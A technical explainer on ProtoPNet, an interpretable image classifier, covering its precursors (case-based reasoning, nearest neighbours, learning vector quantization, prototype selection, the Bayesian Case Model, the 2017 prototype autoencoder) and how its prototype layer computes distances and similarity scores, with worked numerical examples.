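# ProtoPNet: how the prototypical part network scores images, projects its prototypes and is trained

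## Classifying by comparison with known cases, before 2017

ProtoPNet, short for prototypical part network, is an image classifier that assigns a photograph to one of a fixed list of classes, such as bird species. It compares parts of the photograph with stored parts of training photographs and adds up the similarities for each class. Chen, Li and colleagues (2018), most of them at Duke University, introduced it in *This Looks Like That* and presented it at the machine-learning conference NeurIPS in 2019. They wanted its calculations to follow the way a birdwatcher might justify identifying a clay-coloured sparrow, by pointing to the head and wing bars and recalling other clay-coloured sparrows with the same markings.

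ProtoPNet combines convolutional networks, which it uses to describe an image numerically, with the much older approach of classifying by comparison.

### What a convolutional network does to an image

A computer stores a colour photograph of 224 by 224 pixels as a block of 224×224×3 numbers, which are the red, green and blue values of each pixel. A convolutional network passes this block through many layers. Each layer has a set of filters, which are small arrays of adjustable numbers called weights. A filter slides over the block, and at each position the layer multiplies the filter's weights by the numbers beneath them, adds the products and writes the sum into a new grid. A filter whose weights match a pattern, such as a dark edge on a light background, produces large sums wherever that pattern occurs. Each filter produces one grid, and a layer's grids, stacked as channels, form the block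 that the next layer receives. Simple fixed operations sit between the layers. One of them, ReLU, replaces negative numbers with zero. Others shrink the grid, for instance by keeping only the largest of four neighbouring values.

In ProtoPNet's bird experiments, the grid shrinks to 7 by 7 cells by the end of this series. Each cell holds a vector, a list of *D* numbers, and Chen and colleagues chose *D* from 128, 256 and 512. Together, these vectors form the feature map. A latent patch is a piece of the feature map the size of a prototype, which in these experiments is the vector of a single cell. Since 224 divided by 7 is 32, each cell lines up with a 32 by 32 pixel square of the photograph, but its numbers depend on a wider area because every layer mixes in neighbouring values from the layer before.

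Researchers seldom train all these layers from scratch. They adapt to the new task layers already trained on ImageNet, a very large collection of labelled photographs. These pretrained layers are called the backbone. ProtoPNet adds two more layers on top, called add-on layers, whose 1×1 filters recombine the numbers within each cell without mixing different cells.

An ordinary network then condenses the feature map and multiplies the result by a weight matrix, the last layer, to get one total per class. This total is the class's logit. The softmax function turns the logits $z_1, \dots, z_K$ into probabilities:

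$$p_k = \frac{e^{z_k}}{\sum_j e^{z_j}}$$

Logits of 2, 1 and 0 give probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. Training uses gradient descent, which adjusts all the weights in many small steps, each in the direction that lowers a loss. The loss is a number that grows as the probability of the correct class falls.

### Explanations after the fact and explanations built in

Inspecting this chain reveals little about why the sparrow's logit came out highest, because the network has millions of weights and the channels of its feature map are unlabelled. Post-hoc analysis, as Chen and colleagues call it, leaves the network unchanged and constructs an explanation after training. It includes activation maximisation, which searches for the input that most excites a chosen unit, and saliency maps, which mark the pixels with the greatest influence on a class score. Chen and colleagues object that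 such methods do not show how the network actually reaches its decision. A saliency map is computed from the network's real weights, but two networks that rely on the same region for different reasons can produce the same map. Attention models, which weight some regions of the image more heavily as part of the computation itself, come closer to showing how the decision is made, but they indicate only where the decisive region is, not what it resembles.

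The alternative is to design the classifier so that its explanation is its computation. If it computes each logit as a weighted sum of similarities between the image and a few stored examples, anyone can recompute the logit exactly from the similarities and weights. This guarantee covers only the step from similarities to logits. A deep backbone still produces the vectors being compared, and why it puts two patches close together remains as obscure as before. The value of such a design therefore depends heavily on what the stored examples are and whether a person can recognise the likeness. Researchers had worked on both questions for decades, mostly without neural networks.

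### Cases, neighbours and movable prototypes

Case-based reasoning, in the broad sense, means deciding about a new case by comparing it with past ones. Aamodt and Plaza (1994), in *Case-Based Reasoning*, give the example of a physician whose patient's symptoms remind him of someone he treated two weeks earlier, and who reuses that diagnosis and treatment. They trace the field to Roger Schank's theory of memory and count CYRUS as its first system. Janet Kolodner built CYRUS at Yale to answer questions about the travels and meetings of Cyrus Vance, a former US Secretary of State. Aamodt and Plaza's account of the method became the standard one and has four steps: retrieve the most similar past case, reuse its solution, revise it after a test, and retain the new experience for later.

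Among the systems they describe, PROTOS, by Ray Bareiss and Bruce Porter, most resembles later prototype classifiers. It filed cases under categories and ranked the cases in each category by how typical they were. Given a new problem, it followed links from the problem's features to a category and then to that category's most typical cases. The design was based on Wittgenstein's observation that everyday concepts such as "bird" or "chair" are hard to define by necessary and sufficient features. One way around this difficulty is to define a concept by its instances.

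Classification needs only part of the four-step cycle, because the class of the most similar past case becomes the answer without being adapted. Aamodt and Plaza call this exemplar-based reasoning. They write that a typical case has a richer internal structure than a list of feature values with a class label. By that standard, ProtoPNet is a limited form of case-based reasoning, since its cases are labelled vectors and it stores no new ones after training.

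The simplest version of the idea is the nearest-neighbour rule, which Wilson (1972) credits to Fix and Hodges in 1952. It gives a new point the class of the closest point whose class is already known. Cover and Hart (1967), in *Nearest Neighbor Pattern Classification*, compared its error rate with the Bayes error, the lowest rate that any rule could reach. With an unlimited supply of known points, the nearest one is at practically the same spot as the new one, so its label behaves like a second independent draw with the same class probabilities. Suppose that 90 per cent of points at some spot belong to class A and 10 per cent to class B. The best rule always answers A and errs 10 per cent of the time. The nearest-neighbour rule errs whenever the two draws disagree, which happens with probability 0.9×0.1 + 0.1×0.9, or 18 per cent. In this limit, the overall error never exceeds twice the Bayes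 error. Cover (1982), in *This Week's Citation Classic*, concluded that the nearest neighbour contains, in a sense, half the classification information in an infinite sample.

In practice, the nearest-neighbour rule has only a finite sample to work with, and it relies on a distance measure chosen in advance. It also keeps every training point, which makes it slow and leaves too many cases for a person to review. Prototype methods keep only a small number of representatives.

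Learning vector quantization, which Teuvo Kohonen introduced in the late 1980s, lets those representatives move. Nova and Estévez (2015), in *A Review of Learning Vector Quantization Classifiers*, describe the family. The user gives each class one or more prototypes, which are vectors of the same length as the data, and a new point takes the class of its nearest prototype. Training shifts the prototypes. In the popular variant LVQ2.1, a training point $x$ that falls near the boundary between a prototype $w^+$ of its own class and a prototype $w^-$ of another class triggers two moves:

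$$w^+ \leftarrow w^+ + \epsilon\,(x - w^+), \qquad w^- \leftarrow w^- - \epsilon\,(x - w^-)$$

Here $\epsilon$ is a step size between 0 and 1. For example, suppose $x$ is at 3 on a line, its own-class prototype is at 1.8 and the other-class prototype is at 4. The other-class prototype is nearer, so the classifier mislabels $x$. With $\epsilon = 0.1$, the own-class prototype moves to 1.92 and the other to 4.1. The distances are now 1.08 and 1.10, so the classifier labels $x$ correctly.

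Kohonen's rules were heuristics not derived from a loss function, and some versions were unstable. A later variant, generalized learning vector quantization, minimises a loss that increases smoothly with $(d^+ - d^-)/(d^+ + d^-)$, where $d^+$ and $d^-$ are the distances from a training point to the nearest prototype of its own class and of any other class. The fraction is negative exactly when the point is correctly classified. ProtoPNet's training loss similarly favours closeness to prototypes of the same class and distance from prototypes of other classes.

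Nova and Estévez consider it an advantage that these prototypes are typical vectors, whereas a support vector machine, another kind of classifier, relies on extreme points near the class boundary. But after thousands of small moves, a prototype may not match any training example.

### Choosing real examples: prototype selection by covering

In *Prototype Selection for Interpretable Classification*, Bien and Tibshirani (2011) aimed to give a specialist a short list of examples that conveys a large data set. They restricted prototypes to real data points because, if each data point is an English word, a blend of hundreds of words tells the reader very little. They wanted each class to have few prototypes, close to as many training points of that class as possible and to as few points of other classes as possible.

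"Close" means within a fixed radius $\varepsilon$. Each candidate prototype is the centre of a ball of that radius, and the task becomes one of covering points with balls. The method looks for the selection that minimises

$$\sum_i \xi_i + \sum_i \eta_i + \lambda \cdot (\text{number of prototypes})$$

where $\xi_i$ is 1 if no prototype of its own class covers training point $i$ and 0 otherwise, $\eta_i$ counts the prototypes of other classes that cover it, and $\lambda$ is the price of a prototype. Bien and Tibshirani usually set $\lambda$ to one divided by the number of training points, so that it only breaks ties.

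An exact solution is out of reach for large data sets, because the problem contains set cover, a classic hard problem. The method they prefer is greedy:

1. Start with no prototypes.
2. For every training point and every class, count the points of that class that its ball would newly cover, subtract the points of other classes inside the ball, and subtract $\lambda$.
3. Add the candidate with the highest score, and repeat until no candidate scores above zero.

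They tested the method on 7,291 scanned handwritten digits from US postal codes. The first prototype was a "1" whose ball covered 986 of the 1,005 training images of that digit and four images of other digits, for a score of about 982. The solution with the lowest test error used only seven "1"s as prototypes, but 661 of the 731 "2"s. People write "1" in much the same way, and digits that vary more need more prototypes when all classes share a single radius.

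The method's best solution misclassified 2.49 per cent of 2,007 test images, against 3.09 per cent for the nearest-neighbour rule with all the training images, or about 50 mistakes against 62. The gap deserves little weight. Bien and Tibshirani warn that they picked the best point of a curve, which makes the result look better, and they cite an earlier measurement of 2.6 per cent for the nearest-neighbour rule on the same data. The best solution kept 3,372 prototypes, nearly half the training set, and each one after the first 458 covered only itself, but the first few dozen, which they print as pictures, do serve as a summary. These digits are sharper and more varied than averages from k-means, a standard clustering method that represents each group by its mean, because each is one person's handwriting.

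Bien and Tibshirani believe that allowing a prototype to lie anywhere makes a classifier harder to interpret but may make it more accurate, especially in high dimensions, where any real point may be far from most others. Their method can relax its restriction to real points by adding averages to the pool of candidates.

### The Bayesian Case Model

A real example used as a prototype has a further weakness. It resembles a new case in some respects and differs in others, so a reader who sees only the prototype has to guess which respects matter. *The Bayesian Case Model* (Kim, Rudin and Shah, 2015) presented a statistical model that also identifies them. Cynthia Rudin later co-authored ProtoPNet, which Chen and colleagues describe as very closely related to the Bayesian Case Model.

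The model is generative, meaning it specifies a random process that could have produced the data and then infers the hidden quantities from the data. The process for *S* clusters is as follows.

1. For each cluster, draw a prototype at random from the actual observations.
2. For each cluster and each feature, toss a weighted coin to decide whether the feature matters. The features that matter form the cluster's subspace.
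3. For each cluster and feature, draw a probability distribution over the feature's possible values. Where the feature matters, the distribution strongly favours the prototype's own value.
4. For each observation, draw a set of mixing proportions over the clusters. Then, feature by feature, pick a cluster according to these proportions and draw a value from that cluster's distribution.

Two constants, $\lambda$ and $c$, control how closely a cluster follows its prototype. Step 3 gives every possible value of a feature a weight of $\lambda$, except that the prototype's value gets $\lambda(1+c)$ if the feature matters to the cluster. With $\lambda = 1$ and $c = 50$, a colour feature with three possible values and a green prototype has weights of 51, 1 and 1, so on average 96 per cent of the values come out green. If colour does not matter to the cluster, the three weights are equal. A case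 can mix features from several clusters, so someone's film history might combine the horror films of one typical viewer with the action films of another.

Kim and colleagues infer the hidden quantities from the data by Gibbs sampling, which starts from a guess and redraws each quantity in turn, given the current values of the rest. On a set of recipes, the model found a chilli cluster. Its prototype was a real entry, "Generic Chili Recipe", and its subspace consisted of beer, chili powder and tomato.

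Kim and colleagues also tested whether people understood the clusters better; few of the methods in this history had been tested this way. Twenty-four participants each saw only the ingredients of 16 recipes and assigned each recipe to one of four to six clusters. For half the questions, the experimenters described a cluster by the ingredients of its prototype. For the other half, they used the top ingredients according to latent Dirichlet allocation (LDA), a standard model that describes clusters by probabilities alone. Participants chose correctly 85.9 per cent of the time with the prototypes (about 165 of 192 questions) and 71.3 per cent with LDA (about 137 of 192), a difference far beyond chance. They took about 32 seconds per question either way, and their stated preferences did not differ significantly, so they seem not to have noticed which description helped them.

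The comparison was fair to LDA, because the experimenters reran LDA until its clusters were visibly correct. The result favours showing people a real example over a list of frequent ingredients, but it doesn't test the other half of the model, the subspaces, because participants never saw them. The evidence is also limited because there were few participants and recipes already come divided into parts that everyone can name.

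### Comparing parts of images: the bag of visual words

Photographs do not come with a ready-made list of features, as recipes do with their ingredients. When Kim and colleagues applied their model to handwritten digits, they treated each of the 256 pixels as a feature, which works only when the images are small and aligned. Researchers had already found a way to recognise objects in ordinary photographs by comparing parts. Csurka, Dance and colleagues at Xerox Research Centre Europe described it in 2004 in *Visual Categorization with Bags of Keypoints*, borrowing the idea from text classifiers that count words and ignore their order.

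Their system first detects distinctive spots in an image and describes the area around each with SIFT, a fixed formula that records the strength of edges in eight directions over a 4×4 grid, giving 128 numbers. It then runs k-means on descriptions from the training images, and the resulting 1,000 cluster centres form a vocabulary of "visual words". The system matches each description in an image to its nearest word and counts how often each word occurs. An ordinary classifier learns to predict the class from these counts. On 1,776 photographs in seven classes, including faces, cars and bicycles, the error rate was 28 per cent with a simple probabilistic classifier and 15 per cent with a support vector machine.

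These visual words are prototypes of image parts, but they make poor explanations. Each is an average of many descriptions, and Csurka and colleagues note that a word need not have a repeatable meaning such as "eyes" or "car wheels". The counts also discard position, which is why Zhang et al. (2007) call such methods orderless. The three stages are not trained together. SIFT is not learned, k-means ignores the class labels, and the classifier is trained without changing the words. Classification results influence the vocabulary only crudely, in that Csurka and colleagues ran k-means several times and kept the vocabulary that classified best. Chen and colleagues name this separation as the main difference from ProtoPNet, which trains its features and prototypes together.

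Joint training, however, makes the choice between real and free prototypes harder. Gradient descent adjusts prototypes in small continuous steps, so they must be able to take any value, as in learning vector quantization. Real training examples are fixed, and choosing among them is a discrete problem of the kind Bien and Tibshirani solved by covering. Free prototypes also become harder to show to a person, because an average of handwritten digits is still a picture, though blurred, while a point in a space of 128 learned features is not. To make prototypes viewable, the prototype autoencoder of 2017 trained a second network to draw each one, and ProtoPNet replaced each one, at intervals during training, with the nearest latent patch of a real training image.

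## The prototype autoencoder classifier of 2017

The 2017 classifier uses an autoencoder, a pair of networks that learn together to compress and restore data. The encoder turns an image into a short vector, its code, and the decoder rebuilds the image from the code alone. In *Deep Learning for Case-Based Reasoning through Prototypes*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2017) gave every prototype the same length as a code, so the decoder can turn a prototype into a picture too. The paper appeared online in October 2017 and in the proceedings of AAAI, an artificial intelligence conference, in April 2018. Three of its four authors, Oscar Li, Chaofan Chen and Cynthia Rudin, also co-wrote the ProtoPNet paper.

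### From distances to a class

The network classifies an image $x$ into one of $K$ classes in four steps.

1. The encoder $f$ computes the code $z = f(x)$, a vector of $q$ numbers.
2. The prototype layer computes the squared distance from $z$ to each of the $m$ prototypes $p_1, \dots, p_m$:

$$d_j = \|z - p_j\|_2^2$$

3. A weight matrix $W$ with $K$ rows and $m$ columns combines the distances into one logit per class:

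$$v_k = \sum_{j=1}^{m} W_{kj}\, d_j$$

4. Softmax turns the logits into probabilities.

With a code of (0.2, 0.9) and a prototype at (0.5, 0.5), the squared distance is 0.09 + 0.16, or 0.25. The decoder reconstructs images during training and turns prototypes into images for viewing, but it is not used in these steps.

The simplest version has one prototype per class and fixes $W$ at −1 on the diagonal and 0 elsewhere. Each logit is the negative of the squared distance to that class's prototype. If an image lies at squared distances 0.5, 2 and 4 from the prototypes of three classes, the logits are −0.5, −2 and −4, and the probabilities are about 0.80, 0.18 and 0.02. The network always predicts the class with the nearest prototype. This is the decision rule of learning vector quantization, except that the network measures distance between learned codes instead of raw data points.

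Usually nobody knows in advance how many prototypes each class needs, so Li and colleagues let the number of prototypes differ from the number of classes and trained $W$ along with the rest of the network. No prototype is assigned to a class beforehand. Its column of weights in the trained matrix shows how it affects each class, and all the distances contribute to every logit.

### The four terms of the loss

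The decoder learns to rebuild images from the codes of real images. A prototype that lies far from every such code is a point for which the decoder has had no practice, and its picture may be meaningless. The loss therefore has to do more than reward correct classification. Li and colleagues minimise a sum of four terms,

$$L = E + \lambda R + \lambda_1 R_1 + \lambda_2 R_2$$

where $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ are constants that set the weight of each term. $E$ is the cross-entropy, the average over the $n$ training images of $-\log$ of the probability that the network gives to the correct class. $R$ is the reconstruction error of the autoencoder, with $g$ standing for the decoder:

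$$R = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n} \|g(f(x_i)) - x_i\|_2^2$$

The other two terms concern the prototypes:

$$R_1 = \frac{1}{m}\sum_{j=1}^{m}\ \min_{i}\ \|p_j - f(x_i)\|_2^2 \qquad\qquad R_2 = \frac{1}{n}\sum_{i=1}^{n}\ \min_{j}\ \|f(x_i) - p_j\|_2^2$$

$R_1$ is the average squared distance from each prototype to the nearest training image's code, and $R_2$ is the average squared distance from each training image's code to the nearest prototype. Minimizing them pulls these pairs together. Either term can be small while the other is large. Suppose that three training images have the codes 0, 1 and 10 on a line and that two prototypes sit at 0.5 and 1. $R_1$ is only 0.125 because both prototypes are near a code, but $R_2$ is about 27 because no prototype is near the code at 10. Moving the second prototype to 10 leaves $R_1$ unchanged and cuts $R_2$ to about 0.17. Adding a third prototype at 50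 then raises $R_1$ above 500 but leaves $R_2$ unchanged, since the new prototype is not the nearest one to any image.

$R_2$ is the quantity that k-means minimises, except that the codes move during training as well as the centres. Neither term uses the class labels. ProtoPNet's cluster cost adapts $R_2$ to latent patches and considers only prototypes of the image's own class. Both terms can be minimised trivially if the encoder sends every image to the same point and all the prototypes sit there. The reconstruction error rules out this solution, because a decoder cannot rebuild different images from identical codes.

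Computing $R_1$ exactly takes a lot of computation. Gradient descent changes the encoder at every step, so finding the nearest code for each prototype would mean encoding the entire training set again each time. Li and colleagues instead take the minimum over a mini-batch, the random sample of images that the algorithm processes in one step. The other three terms are averages over training images, so a mini-batch gives a fair estimate of them. $R_1$ averages each prototype's distance to its nearest image, and the nearest image in a mini-batch is never closer than the nearest in the whole training set, so the mini-batch version overstates $R_1$. In the digit experiment, with batches of 250 from 55,000 images, the image nearest to a prototype appears about once in 220 steps, and in the other steps $R_1$ pulls the prototype towards a different image.

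### Fifteen prototypes for ten digits

The main experiment used MNIST, a standard dataset of 28 by 28 pixel grey-scale images of handwritten digits. Li and colleagues trained on 55,000 images, held back 5,000 for validation and tested on 10,000. Their encoder has four convolutional layers, which reduce the image to a 2 by 2 grid with 10 channels, giving a code of 40 numbers. The last layer applies the sigmoid function, which maps each number to a value between 0 and 1. All codes therefore lie inside a 40-dimensional cube, and the 15 prototypes could start at random points in it. The decoder mirrors the encoder.

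They set the constants $\lambda$, $\lambda_1$ and $\lambda_2$ each to 0.05, trained the whole network at once and applied small random distortions to the images in every mini-batch. After 1,500 epochs, or passes through the training set, the network correctly classified 99.53 per cent of the training images and 99.22 per cent of the test images.

They trained two comparison networks in the same way to see how the interpretable parts affected accuracy. One had an ordinary layer with 15 outputs in place of the prototype layer and reached 99.24 per cent. The other also lacked the decoder and used ReLU instead of the sigmoid, which makes it a plain convolutional network, and it reached 99.23 per cent. The prototype network made 78 mistakes on the 10,000 test images, compared with 76 and 77 for the other two. The prototypes caused no measurable loss of accuracy here, but MNIST is an easy test,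 because a plain network had already reached 99.2 per cent in 1998.

The autoencoder also reconstructed images well. Its average squared error of 4.22, spread over 784 pixels, is a typical error of about 7 per cent of the range from black to white. The decoded prototypes are sharp and mostly look like real handwriting. There are three 6s, three 2s, two 3s and one of each other digit. The 6s differ in where the loop closes and the 3s in their curvature, so the extra prototypes represent variants of a digit. Bien and Tibshirani's covering method similarly used more prototypes for the 2 than for the 1.

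For 14 of the 15 prototypes, the most negative weight in $W$ is the one for the digit that the prototype's picture resembles. When a digit has only one prototype, this weight is between −17.5 and −25.7. If several prototypes resemble the same digit, their weights for it add up to a similar or somewhat larger magnitude. For example, the three 6s have weights of −11.12, −10.56 and −11.20.

The weights are negative because the prototype layer outputs distances. Li and colleagues print the complete weight matrix, so readers can calculate a logit step by step. Suppose an image of a 6 lies at squared distance 0.1 from the third 6 prototype, 0.5 from the other two 6 prototypes and 1 from each of the 12 prototypes of other digits. These distances are made up, but the weights are those of the trained network.

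- The 12 prototypes of other digits all have positive weights for class 6, and together they add about 25.5 to its logit.
- The three 6 prototypes subtract about 12.0.
- The logit for class 6 is therefore about 13.5. The same sum gives about 1.9 for class 5 and a negative number for every other class, so softmax puts the probability of a 6 above 99.99 per cent.

The positive part of the class 6 score comes entirely from the image's distance from other digits. A close match with a 6 prototype only keeps the deduction small, and an image that matches one style of 6 still loses points for its distance from the other two. With these weights, the network classifies an image more by "this is unlike everything else" than by "this looks like that". Li and colleagues trace a real test image through the network, and it fits this pattern. Its three smallest distances were to the three 6 prototypes,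 the third of which was clearly the nearest, and the network gave class 6 a probability of 99.99 per cent.

The one exception among the 15 prototypes looks like a 2, but its weight for class 2 is only −2.69, against −4.82 for class 7 and −4.14 for class 8. Li and colleagues suggest that the picture resembles a 7 with its tail hidden and an 8 with two of its ends joined. That may be right, but they are interpreting the picture after training, which is the kind of guesswork they wanted to make unnecessary.

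*Interpretable Deep Prototype-Based Neural Networks* (2025) studies this kind of mismatch. It describes networks that stack several prototype layers and keep versions of $R_1$ and $R_2$ for each. In one experiment, a network classifies accurately on a two-class task while displaying a prototype that looks like a 0 but that it treats internally more like a 1. This shows that a decoded picture alone doesn't prove what a prototype does, and that a reader has to check the weights as well. The experiment doesn't show how often the mismatch arises by itself, because the researchers built the task to produce it.

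### Cars and clothes

In the car experiment, the network classified images by the angle from which a car is seen. The computer-rendered colour images, 64 by 64 pixels in size, show each car from 11 angles between −75 and 75 degrees. Li and colleagues trained on 169 cars (1,859 images) and tested on 14 others (154 images), with 11 prototypes for the 11 classes. Test accuracy was 93.5 per cent, compared with 94.2 per cent for a network without the decoder and the prototype layer, a difference of one image. Training accuracy was 98.2 per cent, compared with 99.8 per cent. Li and colleagues report that $R_1$ and $R_2$ seem to reduce overfitting in their experiments, meaning a network's tendency to do better on its training images than on new ones. The gap between training and test accuracy is a little smaller here with the two terms, but the test set is too small to confirm the effect.

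They also used the cars to show what each interpretability term contributes, by leaving terms out and drawing the prototypes again. Without $R_1$, the prototypes no longer looked like real images, whether or not $R_2$ was present. When only $R_2$ was left out, several prototypes looked alike and the set did not cover all the kinds of input. Both results are consistent with the formulas for the two terms, but the reader has to judge these results by eye from the pictures.

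The third data set, Fashion-MNIST, has the same format as the digits but shows ten types of clothing, with 60,000 training and 10,000 test images. The same network reached 89.95 per cent on the test images. Published results for plain convolutional networks of similar size ranged from 87.6 to 92.5 per cent, so the interpretable network was in the middle of the range. Every class had at least one prototype representing it.

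In both experiments the decoded prototypes lacked detail. The 11 cars all had the same average colour, and the clothes had lost their stripes, collars and textures. Li and colleagues take this as a sign that the network had learned what matters, since colour doesn't indicate a car's angle and a garment's outline is more informative than its pattern. The training loss could also explain the missing detail, because a decoder trained to minimise squared error does best by outputting an average wherever the code leaves a detail open. Either way, the decoded prototypes are not actual images from the datasets.

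### Near a real case, but not equal to one

Li and colleagues define a prototype as an example that is very close or identical to an observation in the training set, in contrast to prototypes that merely combine several observations. $R_1$ is the only term in the loss that pulls prototypes towards training observations, and training balances it against the other terms.

How close a prototype gets to a real code can be worked out for a simplified case in which classification is left out and the codes are held still. In the digit experiment, $R_1$ pulls each prototype towards the nearest code with a strength of 0.05 divided by 15, because the term averages over 15 prototypes. $R_2$ pulls the prototype towards the mean code of the images that have it as their nearest prototype. If the images divide evenly among the prototypes, this pull is equally strong, so the prototype comes to rest midway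 between that mean and the nearest real code. The cross-entropy, whose weight in the loss is 20 times that of $R_1$, then moves the prototype in whatever direction helps classification. The encoder can narrow the gap between prototype and code by moving the codes, but the loss doesn't require the gap to close.

A larger $\lambda_1$ would shrink the distance without making it zero. ProtoPNet instead requires equality, which it achieves by replacing each prototype with a real latent patch, a step called projection.

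Later work shows that without such a pull, a few prototypes can attract nearly all the images. Gautam, Boubekki and colleagues (2022), in *ProtoVAE*, kept the decoded prototypes but replaced the plain autoencoder with a variational one, which encodes each image as a small cloud of points and trains the decoder on random points from that cloud. They chose it because learned prototypes can end up far from the training data and then decode poorly. Their loss gathers the codes around the prototypes of their class, as $R_2$ does, but has no counterpart to $R_1$. Blanchard, Ducottet and colleagues (2026), in *ProtoGMVAE*, retrained this network with 20 prototypes to tell odd from even digits. Nearly all the test images lay nearest to a few prototypes, and most of the other prototypes decoded as abstract shapes. Blanchard and colleagues were promoting a rival method, and a task that puts five digits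 in one class suits it, but the formula for $R_2$ also leads one to expect this problem.

### Natural images and whole images

When Chen and colleagues introduced ProtoPNet, they named two limits of the 2017 design. One is that the decoder fails to produce realistic prototypes when the network learns from natural images, such as the small colour photographs of animals and vehicles in CIFAR-10. A digit is a few strokes on an empty background, so 40 numbers describe it well. A photograph of a deer also includes scenery, lighting and a pose. A short code must leave out most of that detail, and the decoder fills in what is missing with averages.

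Other researchers had the same problem. *AutoProtoNet* (2022) added a decoder to a prototypical network, a type of classifier that represents each class by the mean vector of a few examples. On CIFAR-FS, another set of small photographs, the decoded prototypes were generally too blurry to help a person judge what the network had learned. According to the paper, the low resolution of the images may be part of the reason.

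Variational autoencoders have since loosened this limit, at least for accuracy. On CIFAR-10, Gautam and colleagues reported 84.6 per cent for their network, ProtoVAE, against 83.9 per cent for an ordinary network with the same encoder. The method of Blanchard and colleagues reached 82.0 per cent, but its decoded prototypes lay closer to the actual images than ProtoVAE's. Their method places images that look alike close together in the latent space, which improves the pictures. They attribute the lost accuracy to the same property, because images that look alike sometimes belong to different classes, and classification and reconstruction then conflict. Recognising bird species consists largely of such cases, and all these tests used images of at most 32 by 32 pixels.

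Chen and colleagues also named a limit that even a perfect decoder would not remove. Each prototype in the 2017 network has the same shape as an entire code, so it represents an entire image, and the single number $d_j$ compares everything in one image with everything in another. This suits centred digits and cars on a plain background. But two photographs of the same sparrow, one showing it perched among leaves and the other in flight, share little except the few markings that identify the species, and a distance between whole images mixes those markings with everything else. A match between whole birds also explains less, because it doesn't show which features matter, as the Bayesian Case Model's subspaces had. Chen and colleagues kept the squared distances, dropped the decoder, and made their prototypes smaller than the feature map so that each could be compared separately with every part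 of an image.

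## How ProtoPNet scores an image, 2018 to 2019

ProtoPNet scores an image in the same four steps in Chen and colleagues' 2018 preprint and their 2019 conference paper. The example here is a photograph of a bird, 224 by 224 pixels, scored by a network trained on the 200 species in CUB-200-2011, a data set that researchers have also used to test most later prototype networks.

1. The convolutional layers turn the photograph into a feature map of 7 by 7 cells, each holding a vector of *D* numbers.
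2. The prototype layer measures the distance from each of its 2,000 prototypes to each of the 49 vectors and converts the distances into similarities. Every prototype gets its own 7 by 7 grid of similarities, its activation map.
3. The network keeps only the largest value in each activation map. This value is the prototype's similarity score.
4. The last layer multiplies the 2,000 scores by its weights and adds up the products, which gives one logit per species.

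Softmax then turns the 200 logits into probabilities, as in any other classifier.

### The feature map and the prototypes

For the 2018 version, Chen and colleagues used the 13 convolutional layers of VGG-16, a standard network, as the backbone. In 2019 they also built ProtoPNets on VGG-19, two ResNets and two DenseNets. Backbones output different numbers of channels, and the two add-on layers convert this output to the chosen depth *D*. Chen and colleagues chose *D* by cross-validation, training with each candidate value on part of the data and comparing the results on the rest.

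The first add-on layer ends in ReLU and the second in the sigmoid function,

$$\sigma(x) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-x}}$$

which keeps every value between 0 and 1, as it did in the 2017 encoder. Each latent patch is therefore a point inside a cube with *D* dimensions and sides of length 1. If *D* is 128, the squared distance between two points in this cube can never exceed 128, and for two points picked uniformly at random it averages about 21. These figures give a sense of scale for the much smaller distances that produce high scores.

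Each prototype is also a vector of *D* numbers, the shape of a single cell. The design allows larger prototypes, such as 2 by 2 cells, but Chen and colleagues used single cells in their experiments. They assigned ten prototypes to each species before training, whereas in the 2017 network a prototype's class emerged only from the trained weights. Projection later sets every prototype equal to a latent patch, so the prototypes lie in the same cube as the patches.

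The 2018 preprint includes a second version, trained on 336 by 336 pixel crops with 2,400 prototypes, twelve per species. Chen and colleagues named two advantages of the larger images. Each latent patch corresponds to a smaller share of the photograph, so the patch alone often shows which part of the bird it represents. The activation map also has more cells, so it is smoother when enlarged to the photograph's size.

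### Measuring distance with a convolution

One photograph requires 2,000 × 49, or 98,000, squared distances. A convolution can't compute a distance directly, because it only adds up products. But squaring out the distance between a latent patch $z$ and a prototype $p$ gives three sums over the channels $c$:

$$\|z-p\|_2^2 = \sum_{c} z_c^2 \;-\; 2\sum_{c} z_c\,p_c \;+\; \sum_{c} p_c^2$$

A 1×1 filter whose weights are the numbers in $p$ computes the middle sum at each cell. Convolving the feature map with all 2,000 prototypes as filters gives this sum for every pair of cell and prototype at once. The first sum comes from squaring each entry of the feature map and convolving the result with filters whose weights are all 1. The third sum is one number per prototype, the same for every cell and image.

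For the patch (0.9, 0.1) and the prototype (0.5, 0.5), the patch's squared entries sum to 0.82, the prototype's squared entries sum to 0.5, and the products of their matching entries sum to 0.5. The squared distance is 0.82 − 2 × 0.5 + 0.5, or 0.32. Computing it directly as 0.4² + 0.4² gives the same result.

In *Similarity or distance?*, a post on the PyTorch forum, a user quoted the function from ProtoPNet's official code that computes these distances and wondered how a convolution, which seems to measure similarity, could yield a distance. It can because the function combines the three sums into a squared distance. In the quoted example, a batch of 80 images enters as a block of 80×128×7×7 numbers and leaves as 80×2000×7×7, one 7 by 7 grid of distances for every image and prototype. A squared distance cannot be negative, but rounding in the subtraction can push the computed value slightly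 below zero. The ReLU at the end of the function sets such values back to zero.

Apart from a few additions, the prototype layer is an ordinary convolution, so it adds little to the running time of the network.

### Turning distance into similarity

The published formula for the score of prototype $p_j$, with $z$ now standing for the whole feature map and $\tilde z$ for one of its latent patches, is

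$$g_{p_j}(z) = \max_{\tilde z}\ \log\frac{\|\tilde z - p_j\|_2^2 + 1}{\|\tilde z - p_j\|_2^2 + \epsilon}$$

where log is the natural logarithm and $\epsilon$ is a small positive constant. *This Looks Like Those* (2023), which introduces a later prototype network, gives the reason for the constant: it prevents numerical overflow. Without it, a patch identical to the prototype would lead to a division by zero.

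The 2018 preprint has a slightly different expression. With $d^2$ for the squared distance, it reads

$$\log\left(1 + \frac{1}{d^2+\epsilon}\right) = \log\frac{d^2+1+\epsilon}{d^2+\epsilon}$$

The preprint's formula differs only by an extra $\epsilon$ in the numerator, which makes its value larger by $\log(1 + \epsilon/(d^2+1))$. This difference is always less than $\epsilon$. The table below uses $\epsilon = 0.0001$.

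| Squared distance | Published formula (2019) | Preprint formula (2018) |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 9.2103 | 9.2104 |
| 0.001 | 6.8134 | 6.8135 |
| 0.01 | 4.6052 | 4.6053 |
| 0.1 | 2.3969 | 2.3970 |
| 1 | 0.6930 | 0.6931 |
| 4 | 0.2231 | 0.2231 |

A smaller $\epsilon$ would mainly raise the maximum score. With $\epsilon = 0.00001$, an exact match scores 11.51, while the score at a squared distance of 0.01 hardly changes.

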